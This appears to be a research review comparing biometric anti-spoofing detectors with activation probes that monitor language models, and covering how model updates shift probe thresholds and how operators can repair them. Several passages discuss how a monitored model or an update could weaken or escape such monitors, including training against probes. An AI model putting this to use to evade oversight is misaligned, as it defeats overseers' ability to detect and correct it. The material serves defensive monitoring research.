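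Certification rules also treat each type of fake separately. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, defines an accept rate for each type. A fake counts as accepted only if it gets past both the attack detector and the matcher. A January 2018 version required a rate below 50% for every type and below 20% for most of them. A 2021 revision set limits of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification.

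Even separate error rates for one set of types may not apply to another. The age, thickness and moisture of a fake finger all affect detection, and ISO/IEC points out that such differences make it easy to define tens of thousands of types with current materials. A more skilled tester may also fool the system more often with the same type.

Activation monitors can perform just as unevenly. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini missed far more attacks disguised as stories than attacks in long inputs.

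### Texture and image cues

The cheapest attack detectors use only the image the matcher already has. According to the fingerprint survey, fakes often lack pores, and making them can leave air bubbles, breaks in the ridges or an unnatural sheen. Older detectors describe such texture with a fixed formula. Local binary patterns, for instance, record whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter or darker than it. The software counts how often each combination occurs, and a classifier learns which counts are typical of fakes.

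Newer detectors use neural networks that learn the cues from examples. One design from 2015 cut each fingerprint into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, classified every square and combined the results by vote. Face detectors can also use motion, because the face and background in a printed photograph move together.

A fake can pass such a test by reproducing only what the sensor records, at the level of detail the detector uses. The survey also warns that a network may learn a shortcut, such as the quirks of one sensor or of particular people's fingers, instead of signs of a fake. Results then look too good if the same people appear in the training and test data. Raghav's probe for leaked secrets learned a comparable shortcut.

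### Extra sensors

Other detectors measure something that an ordinary camera or fingerprint scanner does not record. A depth sensor can show that a photograph is flat. Marcel reports that even the average temperature of regions of the face is effective against simpler fakes, and that infrared light at around 1,450 nanometres separates skin well from other materials. For fingers, optical coherence tomography can image skin layers to a depth of about 3 millimetres.

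An adversary would then have to reproduce several physical properties in the same object, such as shape, temperature and the way skin reflects invisible light. Reproducing one does little to help with the others. Measuring these properties requires special hardware, which *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to use in low-cost systems.

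### Involuntary signs of life

Blood absorbs light, so each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. Remote photoplethysmography uses this effect to find a pulse in ordinary video. Software tracks the face, averages the colour of the skin in each frame, keeps only the changes that could come from a human heartbeat and looks for a regular rhythm. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey, explains that masks and printed paper let little light through, which makes the signal noisier. Some fingerprint scanners use an added sensor to measure blood flow or blood oxygen.

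To fool a pulse check, an adversary has to reproduce a rhythm over time as well as an appearance. But a replayed video of a real person may still contain a weak pulse, and a good face swap can carry over the pulse of the original performer. A pulse is therefore evidence that a living person was in front of some camera at some time, but not that the right person is present now. Pulse checks also need longer recordings than checks based on image cues, and they work poorly with movement, bad lighting or low-quality video.

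### Challenge-response tests

A challenge-response test checks that the signal is a reaction to something happening now. Schuckers distinguishes voluntary responses, such as blinking at a set time or reading out random words, from involuntary ones, such as the pupil's reaction to light.

*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) explains why the prompt has to be random, using an eye test that varies the position and brightness of what the person sees. A recording shows reactions to an earlier prompt, so the reactions do not correlate with the current one. A fake generated on the spot can react to the current prompt but takes time to compute, and the test subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the extra delay. An adversary therefore needs a fake that responds correctly to an unknown prompt almost at once.

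Challenges work against simple replays, according to *A-Live* (2026), but live face swaps can copy the movements of the person behind them. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much random gestures help against such swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with one of two programs replacing their face. In each session, they sat still for two seconds and then performed five to nine actions. An existing image-based detector, which had not been trained on examples from either program, scored the video.

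The detector's AUROC was 0.878 for the two still seconds and 0.988 for the average over all the actions. The table shows the results for each kind of action.

| Action | AUROC against DeepFaceLive | AUROC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
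| Two constraints at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single kind of action comes close to 0.988. Some of the improvement may come from averaging over more video, and the experiment had no equally long still recording to separate this from the effect of the actions. With only six volunteers, most of the differences in the table are within the margin of error. The clearest difference is that FaceFusion was harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they sat still. The program has a feature that handles objects in front of the face, which may explain the result, but Firc and colleagues did not test the program with the feature switched off.

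Response time was a weaker signal. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to give a response the system accepted, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two programs, and the average time per session had an AUROC of 0.732. Part of the delay came from routing the video through the attack software. The full system, which also required people to complete every action, had an APCER of 2.8%. Its BPCER was 11.1%, meaning that it rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions, which would be a high rate for a bank's customers.

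### Where the comparison with models holds and fails

Some of these methods closely resemble ones used to monitor models. For instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues added questions after each of an agent's steps, which were a kind of challenge. Varying such questions at random could make it harder for training to suppress the signal for one particular wording.

Reading several layers of a network is only loosely comparable to adding sensors to a biometric system. Temperature and shape are separate physical properties, so a fake that gets one right can easily get the other wrong. But one round of training can change all of a network's layers together.

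The comparison fails most clearly on what the adversary can change. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks in which someone presents something to a properly working sensor, and it excludes tampering with the sensor or its connections. Even the face swaps that Firc and colleagues tested fall outside it, because the face-swapping programs feed their video into the system through a virtual camera. Schuckers reported in May 2025 that a separate standard for such injection attacks was still under development.

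Training a monitored model can change more than any of these attacks. A forger can improve a fake finger but cannot change real fingers or how living skin reflects light. Training changes the network that produces both the behaviour and the activations, so it can alter the signal itself, even for harmless conversations.

Training on a monitor's score also provides more feedback than trying to fool a biometric scanner. Someone trying to fool a scanner may learn only whether it accepted the fake, and each new attempt takes physical work, while training can use the monitor's exact score thousands of times.

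However, the defender has far more access to a model than a scanner has to a person. Developers can keep a copy from before training, run both versions on the same text and compare their activations. They can also record every layer and fit a new probe later, or change an activation and see whether the behaviour changes, as Emneby and colleagues did. According to ISO/IEC, it is generally impractical for biometric testers to store the synchronised signals from an attack detector's sensors and replay them in automated tests. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same results, but replaying the recorded text should avoid most of the rounding effects that Khatri measured.

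Biometric testers usually know which samples are fake because they make the fakes themselves, whereas researchers have to infer whether a model's false statement is a lie. Testers can therefore measure how well a detector handles an unfamiliar kind of fake without first having to decide what counts as a fake.

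## How biometric detectors fare when the fakes change

To find out how a detector handles unfamiliar fakes, researchers train it on one set and test it on another. The second set may contain fakes made with a new material or method, or familiar kinds of fake recorded with a different camera. Error rates usually rise, often from a few percent to between a third and a half, although the best entries in one recent competition avoided this increase.

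### Fingerprints in LivDet 2025

LivDet, a competition for detectors of fake fingerprints, began in 2009. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first edition in which the organisers supplied no training data. Entrants had to choose their own and declare it, which made it harder to tune a detector to the organisers' fakes. The test images came from two optical scanners that people touch and the cameras of four smartphones.

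The organisers used two groups of fakes on the touch scanners. For the first group, the finger's owner helped to make the mould. The second group, called ScreenSpoof, was made from prints left on smartphone screens. Both groups include latex fakes, but the other materials differ. The competition has no official division into known and unknown fakes because each entrant trained on different data. The closest substitute is a comparison of the two groups, since ScreenSpoof is the less common method.

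| Detector | Scanner | Genuine fingers rejected | Ordinary fakes accepted | ScreenSpoof fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | Dermalog | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| UNIFESP | Green Bit | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
| Derm C | Dermalog | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Derm C | Green Bit | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| jiiov | Dermalog | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| jiiov | Green Bit | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

The detector jiiov accepted about 7% of the ordinary fakes but nearly half of the ScreenSpoof ones. Derm C did best on ordinary fakes but had an even larger gap between the two types. UNIFESP accepted far fewer ScreenSpoof fakes, but on one scanner it rejected more than one in eight genuine fingers. Derm C's figures need some caution because it accepted 96% of all fakes in another part of the competition, where each detector worked alongside a fingerprint matcher, and Orrù and colleagues do not explain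 the difference.

The part with matchers is closer to real use, because a fake has to pass both the detector and the matcher. The jiiov system accepted about 5% of ordinary fakes and 26% to 30% of ScreenSpoof fakes, and it rejected 19% of genuine attempts. UNIFESP's system accepted only 0.2% of fakes but rejected 99.7% of genuine attempts.

Only one detector, Derm CL, entered the smartphone track. It classified at least 95% of images correctly on three phones that were also in its training data. On the fourth, a Huawei, its accuracy fell to 56%. It still accepted almost none of the fakes, but the unfamiliar camera caused it to reject 93% of the genuine fingers. A detector can therefore fail by raising too many alarms as well as too few, and an operator would notice the excess alarms much sooner.

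The organisers also tested digitally altered images of fakes, which raised jiiov's error rate on four of seven materials but UNIFESP's on none.

### Similar fakes in a different collection

Detectors can fail even when the kinds of fake stay much the same. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested this in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, using detectors that closely resemble activation monitors. They took 24 general-purpose image models and, without changing them, fitted a linear probe to the numbers each model computes for a face. The probe uses the same formula as a deception probe. For comparison, they trained two specialist networks entirely for the task.

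The experiment used four public collections of face videos. All four include fakes made with printed photographs and replayed videos, but the cameras, lighting and details of the fakes differ. The researchers trained each detector on one collection, set its threshold on separate videos from that collection, and tested it on videos from all four. The table gives the average of the two error rates, APCER and BPCER, so guessing would score 50%.

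| Detector | Error on the same collection | Error on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS (specialist) | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FSFM-FAS (specialist) | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Probe on InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Probe on CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6% | 31.6% |

After training on the Replay-Attack dataset, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset's test videos, but its error rate on the other three datasets was between 47% and 61%. The probe on InternViT-6B was the most accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, but on new datasets it was no better than the probe on CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model about a sixtieth of the size. Low error on familiar data therefore did not reliably predict which detector would transfer best.

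When a detector makes errors at a fixed threshold, it may still score real faces higher than fakes, with all the scores shifted, and a new threshold would fix it. Or it may no longer be able to rank them. In *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection*, Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues (2025) trained four small networks on single collections, some with printed photographs and others with masks, and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy fell from 99% to 52%. They also calculated the equal error rate, which is the error when the threshold is reset on the new data so that the detector rejects real faces at the same rate as it accepts fakes. This averaged between 40% and 53%, depending on the network and the training collection. Even the best threshold would have helped little, because the networks had lost nearly all their ability to tell real faces from fakes.

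### A competition with much better results

UniAttackData+ is a collection of face videos with 18,250 real recordings of 2,875 people and 679,097 fakes of 54 types. Fourteen types are physical, such as prints and resin masks, and forty are digital, such as face swaps and wholly generated faces. The paper *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams trained on relatively simple types and then faced more advanced ones. Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final.

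The winner's average error was 0.144%, and the next two teams had 0.178% and 0.53%. The rest did much worse. The sixth team had an error of 8.1%, the seventh had 11.1%, and the last five were all above 25%.

The winner's overall accuracy was 99.71%, which is consistent with accepting about 0.3% of the fakes and rejecting no real faces. However, the test set may have contained few real faces. AKLab, the third-place team, labelled exactly 100 test samples as real and got almost everything right, which suggests that there were only about 100 real faces. If so, a detector that rejected none of them could still reject up to about 3% of real faces in a larger sample.

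AKLab's method would also be hard to use in practice. The team took 13 faces it knew to be real and picked out the 100 samples nearest to them from the whole test set, but a bank or a phone has to judge each face as it arrives.

The top two teams both started from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, fine-tuned it with LoRA, and created extra fakes for training. Ma and colleagues attribute their success to combining such models with light fine-tuning. The results are consistent with this, but the teams differed in many other ways, so the competition cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

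### Impersonation and concealment in the NIST test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on ordinary photographs and videos of faces. Ngan and colleagues explain that all the fakes were of publicly documented types, so developers could have prepared for them. Several developers' algorithms reliably detected printed photographs, replayed videos, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks, but every algorithm had high error rates on other types. Detectors can therefore fail even on known types of fake, perhaps because some leave too little trace in an ordinary image for current software to find.

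The evaluation tested impersonation with five types of fake and concealment, a separate task, with nine. According to the evaluation, as quoted by the biometrics company Aware, all 82 algorithms attempted impersonation but only 27 attempted concealment. These figures suggest that developers had given much less attention to concealment, which is the closer parallel to a model that escapes a monitor.

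Detectors also rejected some genuine users. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* summarises a vendor's announcement that only three algorithms kept false rejections below 5% in the test with realistic silicone masks. The vendor considers a higher rate unworkable in a real product. It had a commercial interest in this comparison because its own algorithm was one of the three.

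### The heartbeat in fake videos

A pulse detected in ordinary video once seemed a dependable sign of a real face. *Exposing Deepfake with Pixel-wise AR and PPG Correlation from Faint Signals* (2021) states that face-swapping software cannot imitate such signals, and *Countering Malicious DeepFakes*, a survey from the same year, describes them as hard to replicate. This view was reasonable because most developers of the software had not tried to reproduce a pulse. High-quality replays of real people were already a known exception, as *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* warns.

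In 2025, researchers in Berlin tested whether deepfakes really lack a pulse. They filmed twelve people in a studio and measured some of their heartbeats with medical sensors. From these recordings, they made 858 deepfakes with one method and 32 with DeepFaceLive, one of the programs that Firc and colleagues tested. Each fake replaced the performer's face but kept their movements and expressions.

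Every one of these fakes contained a detectable heart rate. In the genuine videos, the estimated rate differed from the sensor measurement by an average of 1.80 beats per minute. In the two kinds of deepfake, it differed from the performer's measured rate by an average of 1.85 and 3.24. The heart rate in the fakes also rose and fell with the performer's, with a median correlation of 0.55 for the first method and 0.89 for DeepFaceLive. The software had copied the small colour changes in the performer's skin.

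Earlier studies had mostly used old or heavily compressed videos, in which a faint pulse is hard to find. Some detectors may also have relied on something other than the pulse. One separated real from fake videos better when it used only frequencies far above any human heart rate. Raghav's probe for leaked secrets had a similar weakness.

The pulse lost much of its value for detecting fakes without a deliberate attack. Developers wanted more realistic faces, and copying the skin more faithfully happened to preserve the heartbeat. This resembles drift more than evasion, because nothing in the process rewarded a fake for passing a pulse test. The pulse was still weaker relative to the noise in fakes than in real videos, and an early version of a detector that maps blood flow across the face had an AUROC of 0.874. That detector also checks whether the pulse varies plausibly across the face,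 though future software may learn to copy that variation too.

### People who alter their own responses

Most biometric attackers make an object or a video to fool the detector. Someone trying to beat a polygraph is closer to the position of a monitored model, because their own body produces the signal. A polygraph records responses such as breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. A concealed-information test looks for a stronger response to a detail that only someone involved in a crime would recognise, and it can measure brain activity instead of these bodily responses.

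Several laboratory experiments have measured how much accuracy these tests lose when people try to alter their responses:

- Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, found that about half of the trained volunteers who had committed a mock crime defeated the polygraph.
- Rosenfeld and colleagues (2004), in *Simple, Effective Countermeasures to P300-Based Tests of Detection of Concealed Information*, found that a test based on brain waves detected 82% of guilty volunteers who did not resist and 18% of those who did.
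- Ganis and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the Scanner*, found that the accuracy of a test based on brain scans fell from 100% to 33%.

In all three experiments, the researchers had told the volunteers what to do, so the results do not show how many people would manage it unaided. The volunteers also faced no real punishment, which may have made their responses easier to control. Still, accuracy fell as much as it does when biometric detectors are tested on unfamiliar fakes, and without any lasting change to the brain. Measuring brain activity was no safer than measuring sweating or blood pressure, even though people cannot observe their own brain activity directly.

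### Which remedies carried over

The simplest remedy is to train on more kinds of fake. In one experiment with eleven kinds of printed and on-screen photographs, networks trained on a single kind did no better on average than guessing when tested on the others. When the best network was trained on ten kinds, its equal error rate on the kind left out was 0.7% for an easy kind and 3.3% for one of the hardest. However, ten kinds of photograph cover most of what an eleventh is likely to look like, and all eleven came from the same collection.

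Varied training data helps less when the new fakes differ more from the old ones. jiiov's developers trained it on data from six earlier LivDet competitions, plus synthetic and private images, and it still accepted nearly half of the ScreenSpoof fakes. Kuznetsov and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99.9% for their best network, but they had pooled their collections for training, so none was unfamiliar to the network. That is a good result for a company that knows which cameras and fakes to expect, but it doesn't show how well the network would handle new ones.

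Another approach, the biometric version of an outlier detector, is to model only genuine samples and reject anything unusual. In principle, such a detector can catch fakes made from a new material, but genuine samples from a new camera are unusual too, so it may reject them as well. Derm CL, which learned from both real and fake fingers, shows how severe this kind of error can be. It rejected 93% of genuine fingers on an unfamiliar phone. In the recent competitions, AKLab's method came closest to modeling only genuine samples, since it looked for faces near known real ones. But it had genuine examples from the competition's own data and access to the whole test set, so its success is little evidence of how well a detector would work without them.

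Researchers have also designed training methods to help detectors work on collections they were not trained on. Domain generalisation trains a detector on several labelled collections and encourages it to ignore the differences between them. Domain adaptation adjusts a detector with data from the new setting, so an operator has to collect some first. *Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation Approaches for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025), a survey, describes both as common responses to the variety of fakes and cameras. The usual test, which *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses, is to train on three collections and test on a fourth.

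These methods reduce the problem but have not removed it. Lorenz and colleagues note that fine-tuning an image model with artificially distorted faces substantially lowers the error on new collections, and that their own probes, each trained on one collection without such help, give a lower bound on performance. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) still describes significant drops in performance from one collection to another. The best evidence for this approach is the success of the top two teams in UniAttackData+. A strong image model was not enough by itself, since the seventh-place team also started from one and had an error of 11.1%.

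Combining detectors can also help. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combinations of algorithms outperformed single ones in the NIST test. The gain depends on whether the detectors make different mistakes. One UniAttackData+ team, LNL, gave its network the ordinary image, the image's frequency pattern and an estimate of the face's three-dimensional shape, and had an average error of 26%. All three inputs came from the same picture, so none could add information the picture lacked.

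Separate sensors avoid that limitation because each records something new. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite earlier work in which images at several wavelengths reduced the average error from around 8–9% to 5–7%, a useful but modest improvement. The NIST test offers no comparison because it excluded depth cameras, infrared light and challenge-response tests. Ma and colleagues note that detectors that combine sensors usually need the same sensors in use as in training, and most phones and webcams do not have them. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey that covers such hardware, still lists defence against unseen fakes as an open problem.

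An operator who cannot add sensors or better training data can choose a stricter detector and accept more false rejections. On LivDet's Dermalog scanner, the UNIFESP detector accepted about 13% of ScreenSpoof fakes, while jiiov accepted about 46%. But UNIFESP would also reject about 13.3% of attempts by genuine users, compared with about 0.86% for jiiov. UNIFESP's rejection rate might be acceptable at a guarded door where staff can check each case, but few people would keep using a phone that refused them more than once in every eight tries.

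## How ordinary model updates move the signal

A model update can make an activation monitor fail even if the model has not learned to evade it. Developers may compress the model, fine-tune it or replace it with a newer release without updating the probe's weights or threshold.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan measured how often updates harm a probe, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests a model should refuse. Duan trained each kind on the original models at six layers, with five subsets of the training data, and then kept the probes unchanged while testing twelve kinds of update. Some compressed versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, training subset and update.

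Every probe in the analysis had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan decided in advance to count a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop and to treat any probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
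| LoRA, added weights merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits and is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to keep the activations nearly the same too. Fine-tuning isn't designed to preserve outputs. Merging the weights added by fine-tuning into the model made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights rather than from how the operator runs the model.

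Across all the updates, 57% of the tests of privacy probes showed a large drop, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Privacy probes may have done worst partly because two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which probably changed the activations that these probes read. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the refusal probes, so training a behaviour does not always break the probe for it. These results come from only two models, and the order could easily differ in others.

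AUROC also understated the loss for an operator who needs few false alarms. For harmful requests, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. The second figure is rough because each test set had about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% rate means only one or two false positives.

Duan refitted the probes in 42 of the combinations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal had moved rather than vanished.

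Fine-tuning sometimes does less damage than this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model fine-tuned on text from a stronger model. AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 across two sets of test prompts.

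The probes still worked even though the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under the simplifying assumption that both groups form round clouds of equal size, an old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the updated model after a rotation by θ, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98%, which was more than cos θ in all four cases. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its score, which makes the angle a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

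### Why AUROC can miss the damage

Tsatsos also counted alarms at the probes' default threshold, the score at which a request is as likely to be harmful as harmless. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A probe can therefore rank requests about as well as before and still raise many more false alarms.

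Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on the older model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then used the same probe and threshold on the newer model. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, and the table shows five of the resulting 18 cases.

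| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.1 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
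| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) An operator monitoring a million harmless conversations would get about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. But AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases, and none met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe.

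Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. About 1% of harmless prompts score above it. If an update then adds 1 to every score, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 9% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC does not change, because every harmful prompt still scores above or below the same harmless ones.

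The effect on detection depends on how the harmful prompts score. If their scores have the same spread and a mean 3 higher, the results are as follows.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The last row is very close to what happened between the two versions of Mistral's chat model.

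Real updates can change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. If the mean of the harmless scores stays the same but their standard deviation grows by half, the false-positive rate in the example rises from 1% to 6%. To check how much these two changes explain, Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores to have the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate in 57 of 63 tests, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. The full adjustment was less accurate on the 22 tests in which the measured rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, with 17 results within that factor of the new rate.

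The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. But these totals probably exaggerate the risk for a company that updates a finished product. Eight of the ten increases came from the nine cases in which the probe was trained on a base model, and most of those updates turned the base model into a chat model. The other nine cases were mainly updates to chat models, and in six of them the rate stayed within a factor of two of its original value. In the two cases in this group where the rate at least doubled, the standard text around each prompt also changed, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

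The type of fine-tuning seems to matter more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Longer training did not make this worse. A possible explanation is that safety training makes a model represent harmless prompts more like harmful ones, and the average activation for harmless prompts did move slightly in that direction. However, each result comes from a single training run.

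Shire and Kim's small AUROC changes are hard to reconcile with Duan's large ones, though the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Duan counted results at six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim's 18 cases use the layer that worked best before each update. At other layers, AUROC fell by as much as 0.106. The studies also used different models, tasks and training data, and Shire and Kim could not determine which of these mattered.

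### Drift that looks like evasion

The update to Mistral's chat model halved the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught. Both versions were public before Shire and Kim built their probe, so Mistral could not have trained the model against it, though an operator who saw only the drop might suspect learned evasion. The update also changed two settings for handling long texts, which may have contributed to the drop.

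In the Mistral case, scores on harmless prompts fell too, which suggests a general shift but doesn't prove it, because training against a probe can leave the same pattern. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful and harmless replies both scored lower on a frozen probe after such training, though the two groups remained separable. A better test is to train a second copy of the model on the same data without using the monitor's score. If that copy's scores fall just as far, ordinary training is enough to explain the drop.

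Operators can detect most shifts by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested this check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. The counting check gave a false warning in 11% of the remaining cases. Shire and Kim also found that someone who controls an update can sometimes weaken a monitor without triggering routine checks.

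An operator with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. Duan trained a classifier to predict which would suffer large drops, using only information available before the update. An operator who rechecked the 30% of combinations it ranked highest would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than with simpler ways of choosing. The advantage was small for language models the classifier had not been trained on.

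### Resetting the threshold

The easiest repair is to change only the threshold and keep the same probe. The operator runs stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the group of nine cases where false alarms had risen most often. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

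Resetting the threshold does not restore detection to its old level. After Mistral-7B changed from a base to a chat model, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. On the second dataset, it caught 63%, down from 71%. If an update damages the ranking, as many of Duan's updates did, changing the threshold cannot repair it.

The averages also hide how much a single threshold can miss by. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless examples an operator needs:

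n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error at about 95% confidence. Estimating a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 examples, and estimating it to within a tenth takes 40,000. With 1,000 examples, the relative error is about 63%, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts could flag between 0.4% and 1.6% of them.

Berlin's own method extends the reset to every threshold at once. At each release, the operator uses harmless examples to convert the detector's raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so other software can keep using the same thresholds. On records of credit card payments, for target false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the converted scores gave rates within 2.3% of the target. Berlin did not test the method on language models, but it needs only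 a score and a supply of harmless examples.

One way to set the new threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts is to choose it so that the same share of traffic exceeds it as exceeded the old one. This worked in Shire and Kim's tests as long as harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up more of the highest scores and pushed the threshold up. On one of the two datasets, the probes then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts. A stored set avoids this problem, but its prompts must resemble current harmless use, and operators need to protect it from tampering.

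### Restoring the probe's accuracy

When the ranking has suffered, the operator has to change what the probe reads or replace the probe. Realignment does the former. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation, h′, into an approximation of the old one. The original probe then reads the result:

s = w·(Ah′) + b

Duan tried this on 216 combinations, 111 of which needed repair, and it succeeded on all 111. The test for success was lenient, requiring only that the repair recover half of the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the actual recovery was much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and realignment returned them to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. As a check, Duan also fitted the matrix to mismatched pairs of activations, which made the probes much worse.

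The old threshold can fail after realignment even when the AUROC is good. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting the matrix on their nine cases with mostly base models, on nine updates to later versions and on nine fine-tuned models of their own. With ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large entries in the matrix, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a method that allows only rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13. An operator who realigns the activations should therefore reset the threshold afterwards. Realignment also requires the old model, or activations saved from it for the same prompts.

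A simpler correction adjusts only the average and spread of each entry in the activation. This worked fairly well when Shire and Kim estimated the average and spread from an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts, like the one they had used to train the probe. The false-positive rate was then 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When they used ordinary traffic instead, which is nearly all harmless, the rate rose to between 5 and 24 times the target and was worse than with no correction in eight of nine cases.

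Refitting can adapt the probe to any change that leaves the signal readable, and it needs no access to the old model. It requires new labelled examples and a new threshold, and it is a poor use of labels when the old probe still ranks examples well. In Shire and Kim's tests, new probes typically had an AUROC within 0.01 of the old ones, so most of the benefit would have come from resetting the threshold. Whether refitting still works after a model has been trained against a monitor is a separate question.

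Relative representations try to avoid the need for a repair. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred fixed prompts, called anchors, and record the model's activation for each. They describe any new activation u by its angle to each anchor's activation v:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u| × |v|))

where |u| and |v| are the lengths of the two lists. The probe reads these angles instead of the activation itself. In one version, the angles come from a single layer, and in another, the researchers first join the activations from several layers into one long list.

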